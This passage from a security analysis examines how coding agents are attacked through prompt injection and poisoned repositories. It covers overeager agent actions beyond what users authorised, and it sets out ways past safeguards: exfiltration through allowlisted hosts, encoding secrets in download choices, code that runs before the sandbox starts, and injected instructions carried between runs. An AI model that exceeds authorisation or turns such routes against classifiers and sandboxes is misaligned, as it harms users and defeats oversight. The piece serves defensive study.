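The highest rate is 5.3 times the lowest (Zhu and colleagues report 4.5, which doesn't match their own figures). Agents only running tests also warned the user less often than agents setting up the project. Zhu and colleagues suggest that fixing a bug makes the agent read and select code, whereas a request to run the tests leads it straight to executing the poisoned file. The same ordering appeared with GPT-5.5, OpenCode (another open-source agent), and Claude Code on Sonnet 4.6, although the overall rates differed a lot.

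Wording had a weaker effect. Very short, vague requests cut the odds of a successful attack by about 29%, but the confidence interval runs from 2% to 49%. The paper also gives two incompatible explanations for the effect: that the agent does less work and so never reaches the planted code, and that it explores more thoroughly and finds it. This evidence is too weak to justify using vague prompts as a security measure.

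A security instruction not to run unverified code made the agent warn users more often, but the rate of successful attacks didn't clearly fall. The warning often came after the code had already run.

CIPR also shows a limit of training models to distrust embedded instructions. In these attacks, the planted code causes harm when the agent does exactly what the user asked, so the attacker doesn't have to persuade the model of anything. A developer who ran the same tests by hand would have lost the same secret. To prevent this, the agent would have to inspect all the code it is about to run and recognise the harmful part.

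### Classifiers that check text and actions

A classifier that scans incoming text would raise mostly false alarms even if attackers didn't try to evade it, because real attacks are rare. Nakibly and Babo found hidden attacks on GitHub at a rate of one in 3.3 million items. At that rate, a detector that wrongly flagged one harmless item in 1,000 would raise about 3,300 false alarms for every real attack. A harness that stopped work at every alarm would be unusable, so text classifiers tend to warn instead of block.

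Claude Code's auto mode works this way. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two checks. The first scans everything a tool returns, including files, web pages and command output. If something looks like an injection attempt, the harness still passes the text to the model but adds a warning to treat it as suspect and keep to the user's request.

The second check applies to what the agent is about to do. Harmless operations such as reading files and edits inside the project folder go ahead at once. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a classifier, which compares them with more than twenty rules and with what the user has authorised. The rules cover searching for credentials, sending data to places the user never mentioned, overwriting a repository's history and pushing directly to the main branch.

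This classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes tool output so that planted text can't reach the classifier, and removes the agent's own explanations so that a hijacked agent can't persuade the classifier to approve its action. The missing context usually doesn't matter much. For example, sending a file of passwords to an unknown server is unacceptable whatever prompted it.

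The classifier has a quick first stage that errs on the side of blocking and a slower second stage that reconsiders whatever the first flags. Anthropic measured the classifier's errors on three sets of actions.

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | Overeager actions missed (52 real actions) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic attempts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
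| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage nearly eliminates false alarms, but it roughly triples the share of dangerous actions that get through. Anthropic accepted this because developers would turn off a tool that blocked one harmless action in twelve.

"Overeager" actions go beyond what the user authorised without any attacker involved, so the 17% is not an injection rate. It also comes from only 52 cases, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The 5.7% is closer to credential theft. At that rate, an agent that made three independent attempts would get at least one through about 16% of the time. We use three attempts because auto mode hands control back to the user after three blocks in a row (or 20 in a session), and ends the session if no user is present.

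Anthropic has since improved the classifier. The company asked Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, to insert synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic gave the classifier more context, such as whether a repository is public, its miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a set of attacks that Anthropic never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

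BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises an outside stress test with a worse result. The testers gave Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, deliberately ambiguous requests and extracted 253 actions. Auto mode let through 81% of those that exceeded the user's authority. Many never reached the classifier, but even among the 160 that should have, the miss rate was 70.3%. The test used intentionally hard requests rather than injections, so its results don't refute Anthropic's 17%, but they do show how much a miss rate depends on the sample.

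For the date library, the rules would probably block the attacker from searching the laptop for other logins or pushing to the main branch. A harmful in-scope change could still get through, because edits to the date code are inside the project and so skip the classifier, and Anthropic allows pushes to the working branch by default. Anthropic reasons that people can review such edits later through version control.

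Auto mode may also miss harmful software that the task seems to need. Willison (2026) doubts that any version of auto mode could catch a malicious third-party package of this kind, and asks for more independent testing. Later in August, an outside researcher got a harmful program past auto mode. Willison reported this but accepted a reader's objection that the model had never followed planted instructions.

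### People who approve commands

The alternative to a classifier is to ask the user. In its standard permission mode, Claude Code waits for approval before running most commands. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) warned that this leads to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic later found that users approved 93% of the prompts, and by August 2026 the figure was 97%.

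Most commands are harmless, so such a high rate doesn't prove carelessness. An experiment commissioned by Anthropic provides better evidence. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it would measure. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

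In this experiment, adding a human reviewer to auto mode would have raised the share of commands caught from 89% to just under 90%. People caught only six of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been independent of auto mode's.

The testers were working on somebody else's code in a test environment, and a maintainer might take more care with a library that thousands of projects depend on. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was about to replace human approval with its own classifier. Even so, approval would still be a weak defence if the true rate were several times higher than 13.6%.

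Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, and that was as severe as damage to a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have given the agent different work in each.

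Many users bypass some or all of the permission prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. According to Anthropic, most of these rules were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. The requests aren't always trustworthy either. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *From Approval to Abuse* that text in a repository can influence which permissions an agent asks its user to grant.

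One remedy is to ask for approval less often. Anthropic reports that permission prompts fell by 84% when its staff ran Claude Code in a sandbox, where commands can run freely within set limits. At that rate, a session with 50 prompts would drop to eight. If people pay less attention as prompts accumulate, as the experiment suggests, each of those eight should get more attention. But even the testers who had seen few prompts approved about 83% of the dangerous commands, so fewer prompts alone won't make approval a reliable check.

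People seem to engage more when the question is worth considering. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those plans are presumably rejected over quality, not security. Prompts about individual commands also wouldn't help the maintainer much against a harmful change that is within the task's scope, because every request would be part of the job.

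### Whether prompt injection can be solved, and why lower rates still matter

The most explicit case for pessimism is David C's article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which argues that prompt injection may never have a complete cure. In December 2025, OpenAI also conceded that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder.

Some of Anthropic's staff sound more confident. Willison quotes Cat Wu as saying, before the auto mode results came out, that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". Her colleague Thariq Shihipar later joked that the company should have called its announcement "defeating the lethal trifecta". Anthropic's announcement, however, says that auto mode does not eliminate risk and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

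David C's argument is about whether safety can be guaranteed, while the test results measure how often attacks succeed, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to. Attacks have become less successful. On Gray Swan's benchmark, the success rate within 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5.

Lowering the success rate of injections helps the maintainer even if the rate never reaches zero. In the invented date library example, cutting it from 5% to 0.2% would reduce the expected annual loss from poisoned releases from $200,000 to $8,000.

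Lower success rates also make attacks easier to notice. If attempts are independent, an attacker needs about 69 for an even chance of success at a 1% rate, and about 346 at 0.2%. Few maintainers would overlook hundreds of strange issues from new accounts, and a code host could block the accounts long before that. Detection helps much less against an attacker who can practise privately. Anyone can run the same model on a copy of the repository, as Khan did with Cline's, and post only the text that worked.

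The risk also may not fall as fast as the benchmark figures, because attackers adapt. If 0.2% of injections succeed and the agent encounters planted text twice a year, the maintainer still has a 0.4% chance each year of shipping a poisoned release, which would still cost the full $2 million. Willison responded to Anthropic's results by redoubling his work on running agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, though he would like to believe that Anthropic has solved the problem.

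## What does a least-privilege token prevent?

If the text in the stranger's issue gets past both the model and the maintainer, the damage depends on what the agent's credentials allow. A least-privilege token covers only the repositories, operations and time that a task needs. GitHub's servers check each request against the token and refuse whatever it doesn't cover, so the protection doesn't depend on detecting the attack or on what the model has read.

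### Five kinds of credential

An agent on the maintainer's laptop can use the maintainer's login, SSH key or personal access token. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* describes these tokens as a replacement for passwords. The older kind is now called "classic", and GitHub (2022) introduced a fine-grained kind that can be limited to a single repository. A GitHub App is an integration with its own identity. A repository's owner installs it, and it works through short-lived installation tokens. GitHub also gives every CI job its own token.

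| Credential | Repositories | Permissions | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's login or SSH key | All that the account can reach | Login: whatever the account may do. SSH key: reading and pushing with git | Usually until the developer revokes it |
| Classic personal access token | All that the account can reach | A few broad scopes | Expiry optional; GitHub removes it after a year without use |
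| Fine-grained personal access token | Chosen repositories of one user or organisation, plus read access to every public one | Dozens of separate permissions, most of them either read or write | 1 to 366 days, or no expiry |
| GitHub App installation token | All where the owner installed the app, or a named subset | All of the app's permissions, or a subset | 1 hour |
| CI job token | The one that contains the workflow | Set for each job | Until the job ends, with a maximum of 6 hours on GitHub's machines and 24 on the owner's |

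The CI job token figures come from GitHub's documentation for an Enterprise Server version it discontinued in July 2026, so they may have changed.

Installation tokens and CI jobs have different defaults, which are easy to get wrong. According to GitHub, an installation token has access to all the app's repositories and has all its permissions unless the program requesting it asks for fewer. In a CI job, naming any permission sets all the unnamed ones to none, according to GitHub's *Assigning permissions to jobs*. An installation token's one-hour limit offers little protection if the agent can get the app's private key, because the agent can then request a new token every hour. The key therefore has to stay somewhere the agent can't reach, such as behind a credential proxy.

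Some developers have to use a broad token. Developers can't use a fine-grained token to contribute to public repositories where they aren't members or are only outside collaborators. GitHub says it plans to close these gaps. Until then, a maintainer who wants an agent to push to someone else's project may need a classic token, which also covers all the maintainer's private repositories.

### One token across public and private repositories

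Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) is an early demonstration of the harm such broad access can cause. It used GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to outside tools. The test account had one public repository and several private ones, and the attacker's text was in an issue on the public one.

The user asked Claude 4 Opus to look at the repository's open issues. The agent read the planted text, fetched information from the private repositories and published it in a pull request on the public one. The leak included details of private projects and the user's salary and plan to move to South America. Claude Desktop, the program running the agent, asks for approval of each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs notes that many users set it to always allow them.

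heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains that the agent could read the private data because it was working on the user's account. The attack didn't need a bug in the server. Invariant Labs concluded that GitHub couldn't solve the problem by patching the server, and DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reported that it had "no obvious fix".

A token limited to the public repository would have prevented this leak, because GitHub would have refused the requests for private data. Invariant Labs recommends restricting agents to the repositories they need, but it considers ordinary token permissions too rigid. It prefers a rule in the agent system that allows only one repository per session, and it makes software that enforces such rules. Such a rule would suit a maintainer who works on a different project every day. But the rule inspects tool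 calls, so an agent that also has a shell might reach GitHub without triggering it.

The same setup is possible today because GitHub still issues classic tokens that can access every repository the account can. An organisation can protect its own repositories by blocking classic tokens.

### What permission to write contents covers

The most important permission for a coding agent is Contents, which GitHub tells app developers to request for git access. Read access lets an agent copy the code, and write access lets it push.

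GitHub doesn't offer write access to Contents for just a single branch or folder. So a token that can push the leap-year fix to a new branch can also push to the main branch, delete a colleague's branch or add a tag (a label often used to mark a release), unless the repository has rules against it. The permission also affects merging. In the bug report *PAT tokens unable to add to merge a PR with the merge queue*, mhemmings describes a fine-grained token that could approve pull requests but couldn't set one to merge automatically until it also had write access to Contents.

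Write permission for Contents covers a repository's files, except for workflow files. Fine-grained and App tokens need a separate Workflows permission to change those, because otherwise anyone who could edit code could write a CI job that used the project's secrets. The ordinary CI job token doesn't get this permission. In the forum thread *Control permissions does not allow adding workflow files*, a user reports that GitHub rejected a job's attempt to push a new workflow file, even though the job had write permission for both Contents and Actions.

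Classic tokens also have a separate workflow scope. GitHub's *Personal Access Tokens Workflow permission* (2020) announced that the company was enabling this new scope on all existing tokens, because some automated jobs would otherwise have broken. Any token from that time still in use can probably edit workflow files, unless its owner has turned the scope off.

It's also easy to grant write access to workflow files by accident. GitHub's token documentation has ready-made links for creating the most common tokens, and the link for updating code and opening a pull request includes this permission. The token's suggested description advises removing the permission if it isn't needed. A maintainer setting up an agent to fix bugs would want this kind of token and could easily miss the advice.

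Even without the Workflows permission, the agent can influence CI. Workflows usually run scripts, build files and tests from elsewhere in the repository, and write access to Contents lets the agent change all of those.

### Rules on the repository

A token's write access can't be limited to particular branches, so branch restrictions have to be set in the repository. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, protecting a branch blocks deletion and force pushes (pushes that can overwrite its history) by default. Ordinary pushes still go through unless the maintainer also requires reviews, in which case a change can reach the branch only through a pull request approved by the required number of people with write access.

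These rules don't apply to the repository's administrators by default. The date library's maintainer is almost certainly an administrator, and a personal access token acts on behalf of its owner. An agent with the maintainer's token may therefore be able to push straight to the protected branch. The maintainer can prevent this by applying the rules to administrators too, or by giving the agent a GitHub App token without administrator rights.

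Giving the agent a separate identity also makes review more meaningful. GitHub can require approval of the latest changes from someone other than the last person who pushed. If the agent pushes under the maintainer's name, GitHub attributes the push to the maintainer, but if it pushes as an app, the maintainer counts as a second person.

Two other settings matter if the agent might be hijacked. An agent that still has its token could add a commit to a pull request that the maintainer has already approved. The first setting, which GitHub recommends, guards against this by cancelling old approvals whenever the proposed changes differ from what the reviewer saw.

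The second concerns required tests, because anyone with write access to a repository can report that a test passed. A hijacked agent might therefore be able to report that its own changes passed. The maintainer can set GitHub to accept the result only from a particular app. Fine-grained tokens also have a separate permission for reporting results, which an agent fixing a bug doesn't need.

A project can use a CODEOWNERS file to assign reviewers to each part of its code by path. If the project requires their approval, an owner of the release scripts has to approve any change to them. GitHub's *About code owners* says that GitHub reads the file from the branch the pull request would merge into, so a pull request can't remove its own reviewers. The CODEOWNERS file also needs an owner, because otherwise an attacker could first get a small edit to it approved and so weaken the rules for the next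 pull request.

Rulesets are a newer alternative to branch protection that also cover tags, which matters if adding a tag starts a release. Only one branch protection rule can apply to a branch at a time, but several rulesets can. Where rulesets overlap, GitHub applies the most restrictive setting, according to Microsoft's *Create and manage repository rulesets*. A ruleset can allow specific people, teams or apps to bypass it, and the agent's app should not be among them.

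The closest thing to a token for particular folders is a push rule, a type of ruleset that rejects any push that changes certain files, on any branch. An example in *7 Cool Things You Can Do with GitHub Rulesets* (ghsioux, 2025) blocks changes to workflow files except by people with one particular role. GitHub offers push rules only for private and internal repositories and their forks, on its paid Team plan (*Available rules for rulesets*). The date library is public, so its maintainer can't use them.

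None of these rules restricts what a token can read, so they would not have stopped the agent in the Invariant Labs demonstration from reading the private repositories.

### Two tokens for the date library

Suppose the maintainer's account can reach 30 repositories, some of them private. The maintainer could give the agent either of two tokens:

- **Broad:** a classic token with full repository access and the workflow scope, and no expiry date.
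- **Narrow:** a GitHub App installation token for the date library only, which lasts an hour. It can read issues and write to Contents and pull requests, but it can't edit workflow files or change the repository's settings.

The token has to come from an app because the shortest lifetime for a fine-grained personal access token is a day. In both cases, the main branch accepts only pull requests that the maintainer has approved, and this rule also applies to administrators. For now, we assume the agent can reach no other credential.

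| Attacker's goal | Broad token | Narrow token |
|---|---|---|
| Credential theft | The thief can use all 30 repositories until someone revokes the token. | The thief can use the date library for the rest of the hour, and can read only what is public elsewhere. |
| Out-of-scope write | The agent can change any of the 30 repositories, including workflow files, wherever no rule stops it. | The agent can change other branches, tags and pull requests in the date library. GitHub refuses changes to main, workflow files and other repositories. |
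| In-scope harmful change | The agent can push harmful date code to a new branch and propose it. | The same. |

A hijacked agent with the broad token may be able to weaken the protection rules on main, because the token acts for an administrator, who can edit them. An agent with the narrow token can't, because that token lacks permission to change settings.

The one-hour limit helps only if the thief takes more than an hour to use the token. A program can use a stolen token within seconds, and an hour is enough time to push to every unprotected branch. But thieves often take longer. The unauthorised Cline release came eight days after Khan made the weakness public. A one-hour token would have expired by then, although an intruder who knew about the limit might have acted sooner.

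The narrow token does not prevent the in-scope harmful change, and no other token that allows the task could, because the attack uses only permissions that the task needs. Of the controls in the table, only the required review could keep the harmful code out of main.

### When another credential is within reach

The table assumed that the agent had only one credential. An unsandboxed agent can use any credential that its user's account can reach, so its real power is the combination of them all. If $T$ is the set of actions that the agent's own token allows, and $R_1$ to $R_n$ are the sets that other reachable credentials allow, then the agent can do everything in

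$$A = T \cup R_1 \cup R_2 \cup \dots \cup R_n$$

Narrowing the token makes $T$ smaller, but it removes from $A$ only the actions that no other credential allows. According to GitHub's documentation, a personal access token can never do more than its owner. So if the agent can also reach the owner's full login, that login already allows everything in $T$, and the worst the agent can do is the same whether its own token covers one repository or all 30.

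On a typical developer's laptop, the agent has access to the developer's login. GitHub explains that git can keep credentials in memory temporarily or in a plain text file, and that they may also be in the Keychain, the Mac's password store. Hiding the credentials from the agent isn't enough, because git can use them by itself when the agent runs it. This is the usual form of ambient authority, and it allows out-of-scope writes even if the attacker never learns the password.

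The narrow token is still worth having on the laptop. If the agent mistakenly tries to push to the wrong repository with this token, GitHub will reject the push. An injection that relies on the token will also fail outside the date library. So the token probably lowers the expected loss, but it doesn't limit how large the loss can be, because an attacker can inject instructions to look for other logins.

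The maintainer could also remove the other logins, or run the agent under a separate account on the same laptop that has none. Either can work if the agent can't reach any other credentials. But finding them all is hard, because passwords and keys accumulate on a developer's machine over the years, and one forgotten SSH key could restore access to all 30 repositories.

Running the agent on a disposable machine avoids that search. Suppose the maintainer starts a new virtual machine, copies the date library onto it, adds the narrow token and deletes the machine when the agent finishes. The agent can still run any command and contact any website, but there is no saved login to find, so $A = T$. The right-hand column of the table is then the worst that can happen to the maintainer's repositories, even if the attacker takes complete control of the machine.

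Disposable machines are rarely this empty. The agent usually needs a model API key, which an attacker could steal, as in the Comment and Control attacks. The machine may also have connections to other systems that don't look like credentials, such as the shared cache in Cline's case. A disposable machine inside a company's network might reach internal services that don't require a password.

Another approach is to keep the broad token and restrict what the agent can do with it. In NVIDIA's *Grant GitHub Push Access to a Sandboxed Agent*, the user creates a classic token with full repository access and makes it available inside a sandbox, where a network policy allows pushes to only one repository. But the policy can't control the token outside the sandbox. If the agent leaks it through the permitted repository, an attacker can use it anywhere the user could. The tutorial also has the user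 paste the token into the conversation with the agent, which puts it in the model's context.

The policy has a gap inside the sandbox as well. It restricts most requests by checking for the repository's name in the web address, but it allows requests through GitHub's GraphQL interface, which uses the same address for every repository. A fine-grained token for that repository would reduce both problems, because GitHub would enforce the limit itself, wherever the request came from.

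## What do a sandbox and a network allowlist prevent?

Limiting a token's permissions does little good on a laptop where the agent can also reach the maintainer's other logins. A sandbox can block access to those logins without a separate machine. The model still chooses which commands to run, but the operating system checks each file a command opens and each connection it makes, and blocks any that the sandbox's rules forbid.

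### How Claude Code limits files and traffic

Claude Code's built-in sandbox relies on operating-system controls, using Seatbelt on a Mac and bubblewrap on Linux. According to Anthropic's documentation, the limits apply to a shell command and to every process it starts, so a test script can't get around them by launching a second program.

By default, a sandboxed command can write only to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user has added. Even inside the project, it can't change certain files that Claude Code, git or the shell would later load as settings or run as code. Without that rule, a hijacked command could plant settings or code that took effect outside the sandbox the next time the agent started.

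A sandboxed command also can't reach the network directly. Its traffic has to pass through a filter that runs on the same machine but outside the sandbox. The filter compares the name of the requested host with the network allowlist, which starts empty. When a command requests a new host, the user usually decides whether to allow it, but in auto mode the classifier does. Programs that don't support the filter, such as most database drivers, can't connect at all.

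Neither limit works well without the other. If the agent can read the maintainer's SSH key and contact any host, it can send the key away. If the network is closed but the agent can write to any file, it can alter a program that the maintainer runs every day, which will later run outside the sandbox with full network access.

The default settings rely mainly on the network limit. Sandboxed commands can read nearly the whole computer, including credential files, because Claude Code has no built-in list of secrets to protect. When it launched the sandbox in 2025, Anthropic claimed that even a successful injection would be "fully isolated" and that a hijacked agent couldn't steal the user's SSH keys. By default, a hijacked command can read the keys but can't send them to the attacker until someone allows a host that the attacker can also read. Anthropic now states in its documentation that the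 sandbox is not a complete isolation boundary.

Claude Code's sandbox would probably have stopped the attack that 0DIN demonstrated on a developer's laptop. According to eWeek, a setup script fetched its harmful command from the internet at run time and then connected to the attacker's machine. Both steps needed network access, which the sandbox doesn't give commands by default.

### Where to draw the boundary

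Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands. The agent's own tools for reading files and fetching web pages run outside it, as do hooks (commands the harness runs automatically at set points) and local MCP servers. A rule that stops sandboxed commands from reading a file doesn't stop the file-reading tool, and the sandbox's network allowlist doesn't limit the web tool. The harness enforces separate permission rules for those tools.

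Anthropic's comparison of isolation methods includes several larger boundaries.

| Boundary | What it encloses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in sandbox | Shell commands and the processes they start | The agent can act through tools outside the sandbox. |
| Sandbox runtime | The whole agent, using the same operating-system controls | The user has to write the rules. On Linux, the automatic protection for settings files doesn't cover repositories created during the session. |
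| Container | The whole agent, with its own view of files and network | It shares the host's kernel (the core of the operating system), and the user may connect folders or credentials that the agent shouldn't have. |
| Virtual machine | The whole agent and a separate kernel | The agent can still misuse any credentials, folders and network access that the user provides. |

Anthropic advises against relying on the built-in sandbox alone for unattended work. It also offers cloud sessions, which run in virtual machines it manages and have a default network allowlist. But it notes that in any setup, an agent with network access can leak what it can read, and an agent that can write to the project folder can damage the project.

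Claude Code's sandbox is off by default, and on Windows it runs only in WSL2, a Linux environment. If a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox unless the user has configured it to exit instead. A project's settings file can also loosen some of the sandbox's limits, unless an administrator or the user has locked them.

The agent can also request to rerun a failed command outside the sandbox. If a standing permission rule matches the command, the retry runs without a prompt. The sandbox may therefore protect the many users with very broad rules much less than they expect. Anthropic provides a strict mode that disables the retry.

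Codex seems to be stricter by default, although the evidence is second-hand. *Black Hat 2026* (2026), an outside blog post, calls Codex's command-line version "sandbox-first". Its sandbox, like Claude Code's, does not cover outside tools.

Copilot's protections depend on the product. The hosted agent that Guan attacked ran behind a network allowlist. Copilot CLI runs on the developer's own machine and asks whether to trust a project folder, but that prompt isn't a sandbox. Defaults change, so a maintainer should test the installed version, for instance by asking the agent to run a command that creates a file outside the project.

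### The date library in a sandbox

Suppose the maintainer keeps the agent on the laptop, gives it the narrow one-hour token and turns on the sandbox in strict mode. The agent needs access to GitHub to read the issue and publish the fix, so the maintainer adds GitHub and the registry that supplies the library's dependencies to the allowlist. The table compares what a hijacked command could then do.

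| What the command tries | No sandbox | Sandbox with default file rules | Sandbox that also blocks reads outside the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read saved logins and SSH keys | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |
| Read the narrow token | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Change another project on the laptop | Succeeds | Fails | Fails |
| Contact the attacker's server | Succeeds | Fails unless someone approves the host | Fails unless someone approves the host |
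| Put stolen text in a public branch or comment | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

The right-hand column comes close to the disposable machine, where the agent could do no more than its own token allowed, but only if the maintainer blocks every way of reaching a secret. Some credentials are in environment variables, which programs pass to the commands they start, and Claude Code removes only the variables that the user lists.

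Stolen data can still leave through GitHub in an ordinary push, as it did in the Copilot case. By default, the filter doesn't decrypt traffic, so it can't distinguish a bug fix from a stolen key, or one repository from another. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can let data escape. It adds that a program may be able to disguise a connection to a forbidden host as one to an allowed host, which a filter that inspects decrypted traffic could catch.

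How much this matters depends on what the agent can read. In the middle column, an attacker could use a GitHub comment to steal a key to all 30 of the maintainer's repositories. In the right-hand column, the attacker could use the same comment to get the narrow token and the source code of a library that is already public. For a company with private code, the source might be worth stealing, and the agent can't fix code it isn't allowed to read.

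A maintainer may also be tempted to weaken the sandbox because some ordinary tools don't work inside it. Docker, a common program for running containers, doesn't work in Claude Code's sandbox. On a Mac, pushing over SSH also fails, and GitHub's command-line tool may fail. To push, the maintainer can switch to HTTPS with a token or exempt git's network commands from the sandbox. Exempted commands run with the user's full access and can reach any host, so this exemption removes the sandbox's limits from the commands that publish code.

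### Data that left through an approved destination

Elad Meged of Novee Security presented several ways around these defences at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026. He attacked the vendors' own repositories in their default configurations, so the vendors couldn't blame careless users. Witts (2026), in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex*, reports that Meged found three flaws in Claude Code's GitHub Action, each after Anthropic had patched the one before. Anthropic removed the agent's shell after the first. Meged then got secrets out through read commands that needed no approval, and finally through Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models.

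In the Hugging Face flaw, Claude Code's web tool treated the whole site as approved, including files uploaded by an attacker. Hugging Face counts downloads, and OSV's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws, explains that an injected agent could encode data in its choice of files to download. The agent could therefore leak a secret without uploading anything. An allowlist that permits a host only for reading may still permit a leak if an attacker can observe what the agent reads.

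The sandbox around shell commands wouldn't have helped, because its allowlist doesn't apply to the web tool. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 2.1.163 in June.

### Code that ran before the sandbox started

Gemini CLI's sandbox started too late to stop one attack. According to Google's advisory, reproduced in Corgea's *Gemini CLI*, the agent automatically trusted the project folder when it ran in CI, where no user was present to answer a prompt. It then loaded configuration and environment variables from that folder. An attacker who could supply those files could run code on the host machine "before the agent's sandbox even initialized", as Novee told The Hacker News (2026).

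Google fixed this flaw, CVE-2026-12537, in version 0.39.1 of Gemini CLI and version 0.1.22 of its GitHub Action. CI users now have to configure trust explicitly, which may break existing workflows. MITRE's *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), the official record, includes a June assessment by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. CISA listed no known exploitation but said that attackers could automate the attack.

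Severity scores are a poor way to compare these two flaws because the version of the CVSS scale changes which one ranks higher. On version 4, the Gemini flaw scores 10.0 in *CVE-2026-12537* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, and the Claude Code flaw scores 6.0 in OSV's record. On version 3, the Gemini flaw scores 7.8, and the Claude Code flaw scores 9.1 in Wiz's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026).

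### Code that ran in the harness

GitSpawn, an attack that Manifold Security disclosed on 1 September 2026, doesn't need prompt injection. When a coding agent starts, its harness usually runs git to find the current branch and any unsaved changes. A setting stored with the project can name a helper program for git to run during this check. If an attacker chose the helper, starting the agent in the project folder runs the attacker's code. A sandbox around the model's shell commands doesn't stop this, because the harness runs git itself.

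*The repo someone sent you can run code before you read it* (Heaton, 2026) reports that in Claude Code and Hermes Agent, the code ran before the user accepted the prompt to trust the folder. In Qwen Code, it ran before the user logged in. Manifold had eight findings across seven agents, and half of the findings were still open when it retested on the day of disclosure.

| Agent | Status on 1 September 2026 |
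|---|---|
| Claude Code, first finding | Fixed in 2.1.196 |
| Claude Code, second finding | Open in 2.1.252 |
| Codex CLI | Fixed in 0.131.0 |
| Cursor CLI | Fixed |
| goose | Fixed in 1.44.0 |
| Hermes Agent, Qwen Code, Grok Build | Open |

OpenAI published three CVE entries of its own for the same kind of flaw in Codex. According to Heaton, no one had reported real attacks using any of Manifold's findings.

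The attack doesn't spread through an ordinary copy made with git, because such a copy leaves out git's private folder for the project, where the harmful setting is stored. The maintainer would therefore be safe from this particular attack when fetching a stranger's pull request through git. Opening a zip file that the stranger attached to the issue to "reproduce the bug" would be dangerous, because a zip file can contain the private folder.

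### Code that ran after the user trusted the project

Datadog Security Labs' *Before the first prompt* (2026) looked at what happens after a user trusts a project and before they type a request. Its attacks used ordinary project files, which a normal git copy includes.

In Codex, a project's configuration could name a local MCP server, which Codex started as soon as the user opened the trusted project. In Claude Code, project settings could change where the computer looked for git, so the startup check ran a program supplied by the project. Neither attack needed a response from the model or approval for a shell command.

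OpenAI had already addressed a related danger. Since version 0.129.0, Codex skips a hook until the user has reviewed its exact definition, and the user must review it again if it changes. But the review doesn't cover the contents of any script that the hook runs. Datadog's attack didn't trigger the review because it used an MCP server instead of a hook.

Datadog has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells a product that monitors coding agents, but attackers already use similar methods. Datadog cites a campaign in which fake recruiters persuaded developers to open malicious projects, and three npm packages that installed hooks in Claude Code.

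The trust prompt is weak protection, partly because it defaults to yes. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* (2026) describes how the security company Adversa AI tested Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor CLI and Copilot CLI. In all four, pressing Enter at the prompt could start a harmful helper program with the user's full access. An earlier version of Claude Code's prompt warned about such programs and offered to trust the folder without them, but Anthropic removed that option.

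### Permitted files that caused harm later

An agent can also stay within its limits and still write a file that a program outside the sandbox trusts. In a study of sandbox escapes in coding agents, Pillar Security found several cases in which the agent wrote only to permitted files, including editor settings and git configuration, and an outside program later treated them as configuration.

Meged's attack on Codex worked similarly. OpenAI's workflow ran the agent twice in the same workspace, with more privileges the second time. In the first run, injected text made the agent write instructions to AGENTS.md, and the second run loaded them as trusted. OpenAI responded by splitting the workflow into isolated jobs.

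Claude Code's ban on changing its own settings files is meant to prevent this kind of attack. The ban can't cover everything, because the agent's job is to write code that somebody will run. If the maintainer runs the tests outside the sandbox after the agent finishes, any harmful code in them runs with the maintainer's full access.

### Repairable bugs, or too many openings to close?

These are arguably repairable bugs in a sound design. The attacks from Novee, Manifold and Datadog didn't have to defeat the operating system's controls, because the harmful code ran before those controls applied or in a process they didn't cover, and the stolen data left through a tool they didn't limit. A maintainer can address much of this by running the whole agent in a virtual machine that holds no valuable credentials. GitSpawn would still run the attacker's code there, but the code wouldn't find the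 maintainer's SSH keys. For the same reason, Datadog recommends using a disposable environment for unfamiliar projects.

Some of the vendors' fixes also did more than block one attack. Google changed Gemini CLI's trust rules for CI, and OpenAI separated jobs that had shared a workspace.

The opposing view is that the boundary has too many openings to close while the agent remains useful. The best evidence for this is that the same flaws keep returning. Microsoft's Visual Studio Code editor had a similar problem with its trust prompt in 2021, and the JetBrains editors had one in 2022. Anthropic changed Claude Code's startup sequence in November 2025 to avoid running git too early, but Manifold later found the old behaviour back in version 2.1.193. According to paddo's *Opening the Folder Was the Exploit* (2026), five of Manifold's eight reports described flaws that other people had already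 found.

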